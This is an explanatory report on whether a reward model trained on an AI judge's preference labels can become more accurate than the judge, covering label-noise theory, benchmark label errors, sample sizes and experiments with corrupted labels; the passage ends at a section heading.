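# Can a reward model trained on an AI judge's labels become more accurate than the judge?

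## The question and how an answer is measured

A reward model is a language model adapted to take a prompt and a response and output a numerical score instead of text. Developers train it to give better responses higher scores. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of building a chatbot in which the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Developers also use them to pick the best of several answers. A process reward model, used for mathematics and similar work, scores each step of a solution rather than the whole response.

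Reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of them marked as better. At first people did the marking, but from 2023 on, developers increasingly used a language model, called the judge. The judge receives written instructions, the prompt and both responses, and outputs a verdict, often after a short explanation. The reward model trained on those verdicts is called the judge's student.

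Some reward models have scored higher than the AI judge that labelled their training data, although one would expect them to do no better than the judge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes roughly the expected view of datasets labelled by GPT-4, stating that GPT-4's accuracy, 86.0% on a widely used test, has "bottle-necked" their quality. Whether a higher score is a real gain depends partly on the judge's mistakes, since training can average out random errors but tends to pass on systematic ones, and partly on how researchers ran the comparison.

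### From verdicts to scores

The usual training method rests on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden strength, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the form in common use, where r is the student's score:

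P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then lowers the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r_marked − r_other)

Here r_marked is the score of the response that the judge marked as better. Suppose the student gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the student puts the chance that A wins at σ(0.8) = 0.69. If the judge marked A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37, and training widens the difference a little. If the judge marked B, which the student gave a chance of only 0.31, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the scores more than twice as strongly in the opposite direction. The loss doesn't depend on which response is actually better, so a mistaken label moves the scores as far as a correct one.

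The student is usually an ordinary language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change how responses compare, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own.

The first reason to train on a judge's verdicts is cost. Lambert puts a human preference label at $1 or more as of 2026, and a verdict from a strong language model at under one cent. For 40,000 pairs, that is at least $40,000 against less than $400. The judge could do the scoring itself, but a student is faster and gives each answer its own score. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the chatbot writes, over thousands of rounds of training, and the student computes each one in a single pass without writing any text. Individual scores also make it easier to choose from a larger set. To find the best of 32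 answers, the student computes 32 scores, whereas a judge comparing every pair has to make 496 comparisons. (A knockout tournament needs only 31, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.) Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, met this problem when they tested both kinds of model on sets of 32 answers, and had to build a separate pairwise task for the judges.

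### What counts as surpassing the judge

A student surpasses its judge when it is right more often on the same items, as measured against labels that don't come from the judge. In a human-labelled test, people decided which choices are correct. In a verifiable test, the correct choice is determined by a known answer, by running a program, or by an error that an expert located. Both kinds of labels count as gold labels. On a test made of pairs, the student gets an item right if it gives the correct response the higher score, and random guessing would get 50%.

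Agreement with the judge is much easier to measure than accuracy because it needs no gold labels. High agreement limits how far apart the student's and judge's accuracies can be, but it doesn't show which is more accurate. A student that agrees with its judge on every item has exactly the judge's accuracy. If the judge is right on 80% of pairs and the student agrees with it on 90% of them, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, because on each pair where they disagree, one is right and the other is wrong.

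What decides the matter is how the disagreements split. Here is an invented test of 1,000 pairs:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 740 | 90 |
| Student wrong | 60 | 110 |

The student is right on 830 pairs and the judge on 800. The 740 pairs that both get right appear in both totals and cancel when one subtracts, which gives an identity that holds on any test:

student accuracy − judge accuracy = share only the student gets right − share only the judge gets right

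In the example this is 9% − 6% = 3 points. The same table shows why a strong judge is hard to beat. The student corrected 90 of the judge's 200 mistakes (45%) and spoiled 60 of its 800 correct verdicts (7.5%). Because correct verdicts outnumber mistakes four to one, the student beats the judge only if it corrects mistakes at more than four times the rate at which it spoils correct verdicts. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the ratio is nine to one, so a student that spoils 5% of the judge's correct verdicts must correct 45% of the judge's mistakes to match its accuracy.

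### The comparisons a fair test needs

Even when the reward model and the judge are tested on the same items, "the judge" can mean several things, and the reward model's starting point before training on the judge's labels also matters. A convincing claim that the reward model is more accurate than the judge therefore needs four comparisons.

- The judge asked once per pair, with the prompt that produced the training labels. The student learned from these verdicts, and beating them is the weakest version of the claim.
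- The judge at its best. That means showing it the two responses in both orders, taking several samples and counting votes, and letting it reason before it answers, with a prompt that the researchers tuned on other data.
- The untrained student. Its new scoring layer outputs noise before training, so researchers have to prompt the underlying language model as a judge instead. If that model already beats the judge, the labels may have done little more than bring out an ability it had.
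- The same student trained on gold labels. The distance between the two versions is the price of the judge's mistakes. This comparison is expensive: Wang and colleagues drew on more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries for about 40,000 pairs.

Whether a reward model is more accurate than an AI judge can depend on the judge's prompt. Frick and colleagues tested the same judges with two published prompts on pairs in which one response was verifiably correct. Claude 3.5 picked the correct response 68% of the time with the first prompt and 59% with the second, and on competition mathematics the figures were 86% and 63%. A small reward model in the same comparison, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, scored 64%, so it was less accurate than Claude 3.5 with the first prompt and more accurate with the second. To avoid this problem, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback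 via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, tried several templates on the untrained model and kept the most accurate one before comparing training methods.

Whether a reward model beats its judge can depend on how repeated samples from the judge are combined. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested judges on shuffled responses and reported the average of three runs, which gives a steadier estimate of the accuracy of the judge asked once. Taking a majority vote over three verdicts makes a different and possibly stronger judge. If a judge is right 75% of the time per sample, the vote is right 84% of the time if the judge's mistakes are independent across samples, but only 75% if it repeats them. A reward model with 80% accuracy could therefore beat the judge asked once and still lose to the vote.

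### Four tests and what their labels rest on

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four sections: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The code examples pair a working program with a buggy one, and the mathematics examples pair a reference answer with a faulty solution. The chat pairs come from earlier chat evaluations, and people checked their labels. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 originally decided some of the harder chat labels, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's verdicts, and that the best models already score above 95%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor on which models score about 20 points lower.

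*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has 1,327 prompts. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the responses, good and bad, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising the stronger author. The code labels come from unit tests and the mathematics labels from known answers, and people checked the chat and safety items. Each response exists in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which makes nine comparisons per prompt. The hardest comparisons are those where the wrong response has the more attractive style. The best reward model averaged 70.1% accuracy in 2024, and Hong and colleagues measured 87.5% for a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.

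Frick and colleagues created a test called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part consists of 16,038 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other part has 32 responses to each of 2,555 benchmark prompts, with each response marked correct or incorrect by the benchmark's own check. Because no AI judge produced any of the labels, PPE is better suited than most tests to measuring whether a reward model is more accurate than the judge that trained it.

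*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests process reward models on 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. Three experts had to agree, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because they could not reach agreement. Checking final answers would not have been enough, because 51.8% of the solutions to the hardest problems that reached the correct answer still contained a wrong step.

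ProcessBench reports F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions that contain an error and one on solutions that do not. The identity above holds for each accuracy separately but not for F1. Suppose a judge is right on 60% of the solutions with errors and 90% of those without, while a student is right on 75% of each. Both average 75%, but the judge's F1 is 72 and the student's is 75. A student can therefore gain three points by marking steps as wrong more readily, without raising its average accuracy.

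### Wrong labels in the test, and how many items are enough

Gold labels contain mistakes too. Suppose a share e of the labels on a test of pairs is wrong, and the mistakes are unrelated to which model is right. Each wrong label reverses the score on its pair, so a model with true accuracy A has a measured accuracy of e + A(1 − 2e). The measured gap between the student and the judge is therefore the true gap times (1 − 2e). With 10% wrong labels, a true lead of five points is measured as four.

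The share of wrong labels can be larger than that. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 test items and flagged the items on which stronger models were more likely to reject the official answer. Among items on which the models did not all agree, they flagged 13% of RewardBench's chat pairs, 32% of RM-Bench's chat pairs in the hardest style setting, and only 1–3% of RM-Bench's mathematics pairs. If every flagged label were wrong, a true five-point lead would be measured as 3.7 points on the RewardBench chat pairs, 1.8 on the RM-Bench chat pairs, and about 4.8 on the mathematics pairs. According to GPT-5.4's review of strong models' answers, 81% of the flagged items had a wrong label or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest, so not every flag is right. In one RewardBench pair, the response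 labeled better states that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

By contrast, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found few wrong labels in a sample of 50 RewardBench items. The items came from those that the study's ten best models most often got wrong, where wrong labels should be most common. Three doctoral students each relabeled the same 50 items, and their majority label matched the official one 98% of the time. The sample is small, and Land and Bikel flagged under 1% of RewardBench's large reasoning section, so the two findings may partly concern different items. GPT-5.4 may also share mistakes with the other strong models whose answers it weighed. The mathematics and code labels look most reliable, and a narrow lead on chat items deserves more doubt.

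Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on older human-labelled tests tops out at 60–70% because annotators disagree. If a perfect predictor of the majority's preference can score only 65%, then e is 0.35 and measured gaps in accuracy shrink to 30% of their true size.

Systematic errors in a test's labels do worse than shrink the gap. If a judge labelled a test item wrongly, a student trained on that judge's verdicts loses the point when it corrects the mistake. RewardBench 2 is exposed to this problem. By Land and Bikel's account, two language models labelled its factuality items and GPT-4o judged its safety items, about half of which people checked. Label errors can also raise a student's score. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels flagged as wrong on preference tests, against 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suspect that test items leaked into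 its training data or that its developers tuned it to these benchmarks, though they could not inspect the data. On a test with 10% wrong labels, that difference in agreement would raise its score by four points relative to its peers.

The remaining problem is that a measured gap in accuracy can arise by chance. If exactly one of the two models is correct on a share d of the n test items, the standard error of the gap g is √((d − g²)/n). When d is 15%, as in the invented table, a measured gap of two percentage points is statistically significant at the usual 95% level with about 1,440 items. Researchers need about 2,900 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gap. If d is 30%, both numbers double.

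RewardBench as a whole is just large enough for that, but its harder chat section has only 456 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. RM-Bench makes nine comparisons on each of 1,327 prompts, but these are not 12,000 independent items, because a model that misreads a prompt will tend to fail several of the nine. The later tests are not much bigger: *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists 1,865 items for RewardBench 2 and 620 pairs for JudgeBench, a test of objective correctness. PPE has enough votes to narrow the margin to about 0.6 points. If a publication gives two accuracies but no count of disagreements, d is unknown, but it cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. For a student at 83% and a judge at 80%, that limit is 37%, and in this worst case it takes about 1,600 items to reasonably rule out chance as the explanation for the three-point lead.

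## How a model can learn more than its noisy labels say

A reward model can become more accurate than its judge because every labelled pair adjusts the same parameters, so the model learns mainly what many labels have in common. The judge's random errors push the parameters in conflicting directions and largely cancel out. Its systematic errors recur on a recognisable kind of pair and push the parameters the same way each time, so the model learns them as readily as it learns a correct rule.

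### Why random flips leave the best rule in place

Angluin and Laird gave this idea its standard form in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988). Each training example starts with the correct label, which is then flipped with probability η (eta), independently of everything else. They proved that if η is below one half, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the noisy labels will come close to the correct rule, given enough examples. Diochnos (2026) restates the core of the argument in a survey, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*.

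The arithmetic is the same as for wrong labels in a test, now applied to training labels. A rule that gives the wrong answer on a share R of pairs disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label is correct, with probability R(1 − η), or if the rule is right and the coin has reversed the label, with probability (1 − R)η. The sum is:

disagreement = η + R(1 − 2η)

When η is below 0.5, disagreement grows with R, so the rule with the fewest mistakes also disagrees with the judge least. Suppose a judge's labels are wrong 20% of the time, at random. A student that is always right disagrees with the judge on 20% of pairs, and a student that is wrong on 10% of pairs disagrees on 26%. Training that lowers disagreement therefore makes the student more accurate, even though the judge is right only 80% of the time. At η = 0.5, disagreement is the same for every R, so the labels carry no information.

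Reward model training lowers a loss rather than a count of disagreements, but the result is similar. Let z be the lead of the better response, meaning its score minus the other response's score. A correct label gives a loss of ln(1 + e^(−z)). A reversed label gives ln(1 + e^z), which is larger by exactly z. Over many random flips the average is:

average loss = ln(1 + e^(−z)) + ηz

Flipped labels add a penalty to the loss proportional to z, the better response's lead in score. If a fraction η of the labels is flipped, the loss is lowest at z = ln((1 − η)/η), which is 1.39 when η is 0.2 and 0.41 when η is 0.4. The reward model still gives the better response the higher score, but it puts that response's chance of winning at 80% or 60% instead of near 100%.

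This result is exact only for a student that can set the lead separately on every kind of pair. A less flexible student has to fit some pairs less well to fit others better, and flipped labels can change which compromise has the lowest loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) recounts earlier work showing that a symmetric loss, one whose values at z and −z add up to a constant, is robust to random flips. The usual reward model loss is not symmetric.

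### The price in extra labels

Random flips in the training labels make a good rule harder to tell from a bad one because they narrow the measured gap between them, as wrong test labels do. A ten-point difference in error rates becomes a six-point difference in disagreement with the labels at η = 0.2 and a two-point difference at η = 0.4. Chance variation in a measured rate falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap (1 − 2η) times as wide takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels.

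| Flip rate η | Judge's accuracy | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Labels needed to match 10,000 flawless ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.6 | 15,600 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 2.8 | 27,800 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 6.3 | 62,500 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 25 | 250,000 |

Diochnos proves a version of this for a learner that chooses from a finite list of H rules. The learner needs at most 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) labels to get an error below ε with probability 1 − δ. With a million rules, a 5% error and 95% confidence, that is about 39,000 labels at η = 0.2 and 350,000 at η = 0.4. A neural network does not choose from a finite list, so these label counts don't apply to it, but Diochnos notes that the factor (1 − 2η)⁻² remains when a measure of the model's flexibility replaces the length of the list.

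Another option is to collect several independent labels per item and train on the majority label. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares this with putting one label on each of many more items. With both approaches, the total number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the probability that a label is wrong, but voting needs slightly more. Training on many separately labelled pairs already averages over the label errors, as a vote would.

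### Students trained on deliberately corrupted labels

Researchers can test the theory by deliberately corrupting good labels. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) did this with a small classifier that reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a ticket. A language model wrote all 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test items. Trained on the original labels, the classifier got 86.9% of the test items right. Replacing 20% of the training labels with random wrong options lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7 points, to about 78%, though only about 60% of the labels were then correct. The classifier had already scored 69.4% before this training, so the labels account for only part of that accuracy. Khan and Misri ran each noise level only once.

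The best evidence on reward models comes from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which used HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 preference pairs with human labels. Wu swapped the labels on a random share of the training pairs and measured accuracy on 8,552 unaltered test pairs. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% swapped, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance level.

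These losses fit the formula well. The factor (1 − 2η)² implies that the 160,800 pairs with 10%, 20% and 30% swaps hold about as much information as 103,000, 58,000 and 26,000 of the original pairs. That is like halving the dataset 0.6, 1.5 and 2.6 times, so the losses are 1.4, 1.7 and 1.7 points per halving. The original human labels already contain errors, but the comparison still holds because the factors for the original errors and the added swaps multiply. The test labels contain such errors too, so the true losses are somewhat larger than the measured ones.

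A drop in accuracy of that size is in line with the usual gain from more data. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite an earlier estimate that doubling a dataset of summary comparisons adds 1.1 points. They flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Most kept 90–95% of their peak accuracy, and the worst, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, kept 79%. As the flip rate rose, the predicted chance that the better response wins moved towards 50% rather than reversing, as expected from the loss formula above.

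The loss of confidence can do damage that doesn't show up in pairwise accuracy. In Wu's experiment, the better response's average lead in score halved when about 16% of labels were swapped in training an 86-million-parameter reward model, and when about 33% were swapped for a 2-billion-parameter one. Wu then used the smaller model's scores to choose the best of up to 64 answers. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less this selection improved the answers, as measured by the reward model trained on unswapped labels.

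*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people graded on a seven-level scale how much better one response was than another. A share of the grades was replaced with uniformly random ones, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model was trained on the result. With 25%, 50% and 75% of the grades replaced, its average score on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4%, 75.7% and 72.2%. Random grades often favour the right response by luck, but at 75% replacement only about 57% of all grades still favoured the same response as the original grades, so the student again did better than its labels. RewardBench's pairs differ from HelpSteer2's and may be easier, which makes the comparison favour the student. Single runs also vary. On RewardBench's reasoning section, the model scored 61.9% with half the grades replaced and 72.4% with three quarters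 replaced.

In a second condition, Afsharrad and colleagues moved grades one level up or down with equal probability. They call this systematic noise, but the shifts average to zero, so it is random error by the definition used here. RewardBench scores stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% even when they shifted every grade.

### Three judges with the same accuracy

Random flips are the best case for a student. How much it can improve on its judge depends on which of the judge's mistakes are random, so students of two equally accurate judges can improve by very different amounts. Suppose three judges each label 1,000 pairs and get 800 right, and each judge's student can learn from unlimited pairs of the same sort.

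The first judge's 200 mistakes are scattered at random, so it is right 80% of the time on every kind of pair. The student learns the judge's majority verdict on each kind, which is always correct, so the student's accuracy approaches 100%.

The second judge always picks the longer response when it is more than twice as long as the other. The longer response is worse in 200 of these pairs, and these are the judge's only mistakes. Because the labels follow this rule without exception, the student learns it too, copies all 200 mistakes, and ends at 80% accuracy.

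The third judge follows the same length rule, but the rule mislabels only 150 pairs. The other 50 mistakes are scattered at random over the remaining 850 pairs, a flip rate of about 6%. The student averages out the 50 random mistakes but copies the 150 caused by the rule, so its accuracy approaches 85%.

| Judge's mistakes per 1,000 pairs | Judge's accuracy | Student's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random | 80% | 100% |
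| 200 from the length rule | 80% | 80% |
| 50 random, 150 from the length rule | 80% | 85% |

The right-hand column shows the inherited ceiling, which is the accuracy a student reaches if it perfectly learns the judge's average verdict for each recognisable kind of pair. That average is taken over repeated samples from the judge and over all pairs of the same kind. In these examples, the ceiling equals the judge's accuracy plus the share of its labels that are random errors.

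The ceiling can also be lower than the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs, and all 200 of its errors fall among 250 pairs that share a cue. The average verdict on those pairs is wrong, so the student learns the wrong verdict for all 250, including the 50 the judge got right, and its accuracy is 75%. If the same 200 errors fell among 500 pairs with the cue, the average verdict would be right and the student could reach 100%. Majority voting over repeated samples has the same threshold. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision models that train themselves without labels, notes that voting improves on a single answer when each sample is more likely right than wrong, and otherwise amplifies the prevailing error.

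Diochnos gives the matching formal model, Massart noise, in which the flip rate differs from input to input but is always below one half. The correct rule still disagrees with the fewest labels. But a less accurate rule can disagree with fewer labels than a more accurate one, because each mistake on a pair with flip rate η(x) adds 1 − 2η(x) to the expected disagreement. A rule that is wrong on 10% of pairs, all with a flip rate of 45%, adds one percentage point of disagreement. A rule that is wrong on 8% of pairs, all with a flip rate of 5%, adds 7.2 points, so training favours the less accurate rule. If a judge errs mostly on hard pairs, training penalises its student only weakly for getting those pairs wrong.

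Length is a realistic choice of cue. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a language model that follows a preference for longer answers reproduces 57.1% of the human votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset, and language-model judges are also known to favor wordy answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes other systematic errors, namely sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, the position of a response and the judge's own knowledge.

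Khan and Misri compared random and patterned errors in a classifier's training labels. They replaced 20% of the labels, either at random or with the wrong option that a cleanly trained model was most likely to confuse with the correct one. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points with random errors and 7.4 points with patterned errors. The student trained on random errors was right on about 83.5% of the test items, above the 80% accuracy of its labels, while the one trained on patterned errors was right on about 79.5%, just below it. In theory, patterned errors at a 20% rate should not change the best rule, since the correct option is still the most common label. But a student trained on a few thousand examples can be far from its theoretical limit. Khan and Misri used the test items to help choose the wrong options, which may exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of error.

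*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found that models learning to add long numbers from their own earlier answers tolerated random corruption of up to 80% of the training labels. Their own mistakes hurt more than random ones at the same label accuracy. The limit for random errors can be so high because an addition problem has very many possible wrong answers, so random errors rarely coincide and the correct answer stays the most common. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so the correct answer stays the most common only if fewer than 50% of the labels are wrong.

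### Mistakes that only look random

A judge that always returns the same verdict on the same pair can still make errors that are effectively random for the student, as long as the student can't predict them from the features it detects in the pair. Suppose the judge is deterministic, but a small change in wording, such as replacing "however" with "but", can reverse its verdict. Asking again about a pair it got wrong gives the same wrong verdict. Over thousands of pairs, though, these mistakes occur in short and long, careful and careless responses alike, so they affect a student that can't predict them in the same way as random label errors.

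Asking the judge the same question repeatedly therefore does not measure the ceiling that the reward model inherits. That ceiling can be far above the accuracy of a perfectly consistent judge, and it can be low for a judge that often changes its verdict, for example one that is wrong in 70% of samples on every pair with a certain cue.

A large student can also memorise individual training labels, including wrong ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) shows that when labels are likely to be wrong, the wrong labels dominate training and the student fits them. Memorised mistakes can distort the rule the student applies to new pairs, even though they do not form a rule themselves.

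A student can exceed the limit it would inherit from the judge if its inductive bias prevents it from fitting the judge's pattern of mistakes. An inductive bias is a tendency, built into a model's design or training, to learn some rules more easily than others. The second judge above, for example, always marks the much longer response. To a student that could not detect length, those 200 mistakes would look scattered. If the judge is right most of the time on every kind of pair this student can distinguish, the student's limit is 100% instead of 80%.

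The order in which the judge sees the two responses has a similar effect. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as a judge, favoured the first response about 60% of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that this position bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality. The usual student scores each response on its own, so it cannot learn to favour whichever came first. If the people preparing the data shuffle the order, position errors reach the student as random flips. If they always put one chatbot's answers first, the bias makes that chatbot win more often, and the student can learn to prefer its style.

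Wu also created label patterns that a single score per response cannot express. In one condition Wu reversed all labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest lead, and in another on the 30% with the narrowest. No student can fully fit either set of labels. If A narrowly beats B and B narrowly beats C, then A must beat C by a wider lead, so a student's scores cannot reverse only the wide leads or only the narrow ones.

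When the labels were reversed on pairs with wide leads, the smaller model disagreed with its cleanly trained counterpart on 23% of test pairs, less than the 30% it would have reached by learning the reversal perfectly. When they were reversed on pairs with narrow leads, it disagreed on 40%, nearly as much as when half of all labels were swapped at random (44%). Wu attributes this to close pairs supplying a disproportionate part of the learning signal. An inductive bias can therefore protect a student from some patterns of errors but not others.

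A student's own bias doesn't always favor the correct answer either. When Wu swapped half the labels, which left nothing to learn, the scores still rose with response length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods for removing the influence of length from reward models that lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people do prefer the longer answer.

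### Getting cleaner labels from the same judge

Developers can remove some errors before training starts, which saves labels and sometimes raises the ceiling.

One method is to train on soft labels. Instead of a bare verdict, the judge supplies its probability p that response A is better, for example from repeated samples. Afsharrad and colleagues write the loss as:

loss = −p ln σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) ln σ(r_B − r_A)

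Suppose the judge favours the right response with probability 0.6 on a certain kind of pair. With one sampled verdict per pair, the flip rate is 0.4, and the student needs 25 times as many labels as it would without noise. A soft label of 0.6 gives the student the judge's average verdict directly. Soft labels alone don't raise the student's maximum accuracy, however. If the judge gives the right response a probability of 0.3, both soft labels and sampled verdicts teach the student to prefer the wrong response.

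Soft labels also separate close calls from clear ones, which can make a reward model much more accurate. Afsharrad and colleagues trained one reward model on HelpSteer2 using only which response was preferred, and another using the seven-level grades. The first made 433 errors on RewardBench and the second made 282. Their method learns from the data how strong a preference each grade implies. They object to the common practice of assigning each grade a fixed probability by hand, such as 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better".

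A second method is to average the judge's preference over both response orders. Suppose that preference, measured in log-odds, is 0.5 in favour of the better response plus 1 in favour of whichever comes first. When the better response comes first, the total in its favour is 1.5, and the judge gives it an 82% chance of being better. When it comes second, the total is −0.5 and the chance is 38%. If the judge picks the response it thinks likelier to be better, it is right in the first order and wrong in the second, so it is right half the time when the order is random. Averaging the two log-odds cancels the order bias and leaves 0.5, which correctly favours the better response and gives it a 62% chance.

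Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders of a pair helps more when the order decides the verdict more often. *AesRM* (2026), which tests judges of video quality, found that an existing judge called UniRM reversed its preference on about 30% of pairs in one test and 10% in another when the two videos were swapped. Exactly one of the two verdicts on each such pair is right, so a judge shown one random order gets about half of these pairs wrong. Position therefore accounts for about 15 percentage points of error on the first test and 5 on the second. Averaging can't always recover the right answer on these pairs, but it marks them as uncertain, so a developer can drop them or give them a soft label near 0.5. If the student scores responses one at a time, averaging mostly reduces the number of labels it needs, because shuffling the orders would cancel the position bias over many pairs anyway.

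A third method is to let the judge give more than one answer. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to classify texts by listing every label that might be correct. On three tasks, the correct label was in the list 14 to 27 percentage points more often than it was the model's single answer. They then trained a small student model on the lists. The student first gave every label in a list equal weight, then gradually shifted the weight towards those it gave the highest probability. This works because the correct label recurs in the lists for similar texts, while the incorrect labels vary.

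On a test of sorting questions into six types, the teacher model was right 72.2% of the time when asked directly. A student trained on the teacher's single labels reached 81.0%, one trained on its lists of possible labels 87.8%, and one trained on gold labels 97.8%. On the other five tasks, training on lists instead of single labels added 0.5 to 3.6 points. Xia and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with fixed features and unlimited data, that a student trained on the teacher's top two labels needs the correct label only to be more common than any one wrong label, while a student trained on just the top label needs it to be more common by some margin.

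This method helps little with a plain preference pair, because a list containing both answers is a tie. It is more useful when the judge chooses among many options. For example, a judge asked for the first wrong step in an eight-step solution could name two candidates and still rule out the other six.

Correcting the labels is harder. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that reversing or softening suspect labels improves a reward model only if the developer can identify the wrong ones accurately. Diochnos shows that when flips are purely random, the flip rate can be estimated from how often a well-trained model still disagrees with the labels. When the rate depends on the input, the developer generally cannot estimate it from the labels alone. For example, if a judge picks the longer response 70% of the time on some kind of pair, the longer response may be better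 and the flip rate 30%, or the shorter response may be better and the flip rate 70%. *CleanRM* (2026) therefore assumes that a small set of clean labels is available for estimating the rates.

Reward models that learn to discount unreliable labels can also help only to a limited extent, because the two cases can't be told apart. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated flipped preference labels, with the chance of a flip depending on the input, including features based on length. The accuracy of standard direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, fell quickly as flips became more common. A method that modelled the flip probability for each input did better, but the simulated flips followed a pattern that the method could learn.

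### A student that copied its teacher's error rate

A chess project from October 2026 shows both halves of the theory in one student model. To build a chess model that follows written requests about playing style, Badanin (2026, *CHSM8*) needed descriptions of 30 million games, each written from one player's side. The teacher, Gemma-4-31B, wrote five descriptions for each of about 3 million games, using the list of moves and a card of facts measured from the board, such as captures, sacrifices and castling. Badanin then trained a student with 1 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of the teacher's size, on those descriptions. The student writes text instead of scores, but like a reward model trained on an AI judge's labels, it gets all its training labels from another model.

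To compare the student with the teacher, Badanin had a third model extract claims about 12 aspects of style from each description, then measured how closely the student's claims matched the teacher's on the same game, after subtracting the match on unrelated games. On a scale where a second sample from the teacher scores 100%, the student scored 106%. Badanin attributes this to the student always writing its most likely text, which removes the randomness of the teacher's sampling. For example, if the teacher makes a claim 80% of the time, two of its samples agree on that claim in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), while a student that always makes the claim agrees with a teacher sample in 80% of cases.

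Losing the sampling noise did not make the student noticeably more truthful. An automatic check compared five types of claim with the facts on the card. It found contradictions, such as a sacrifice that never took place, in 4.7% of the teacher's descriptions and 4.5% of the student's. The student would have averaged out errors caused by random sampling, so almost all of these errors were part of the teacher's usual response to certain games.

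Elsewhere in the project, students' error rates also varied with the teacher that produced their labels. A second teacher, Apertus-v1.5-70B, contradicted the facts in 18.2% of its descriptions on the audited games. Students trained on a mixture of both teachers' labels contradicted the facts in 14–19% of their descriptions, compared with 4–5% for students trained only on Gemma's.

Information from outside the teacher did lower the rate. Badanin removed every set of descriptions in which the check had found a contradiction, about a fifth of them, and retrained the student on the remaining 2.4 million. The student's rate fell to 0.5%, about a ninth of the teacher's. However, the check covers only the five types of claim. Adding the second teacher's descriptions that had passed the check did not measurably improve accuracy, because they still contained invented events that the check does not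 look for.

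## Small reward models trained on PaLM 2 and GPT-4o labels

The chess student ended with almost the same error rate as a teacher thirty times its size. In two controlled studies, one by Google and one led by the Harbin Institute of Technology, reward models much smaller than their judge and trained only on its verdicts mostly scored somewhat below it. In the Harbin study, a student with 3 billion parameters was six points more accurate than its judge, GPT-4o, on reasoning pairs but 33 points less accurate on hard chat pairs. Both gaps seem to depend a lot on how people built those pairs.

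### PaLM 2 as judge and student

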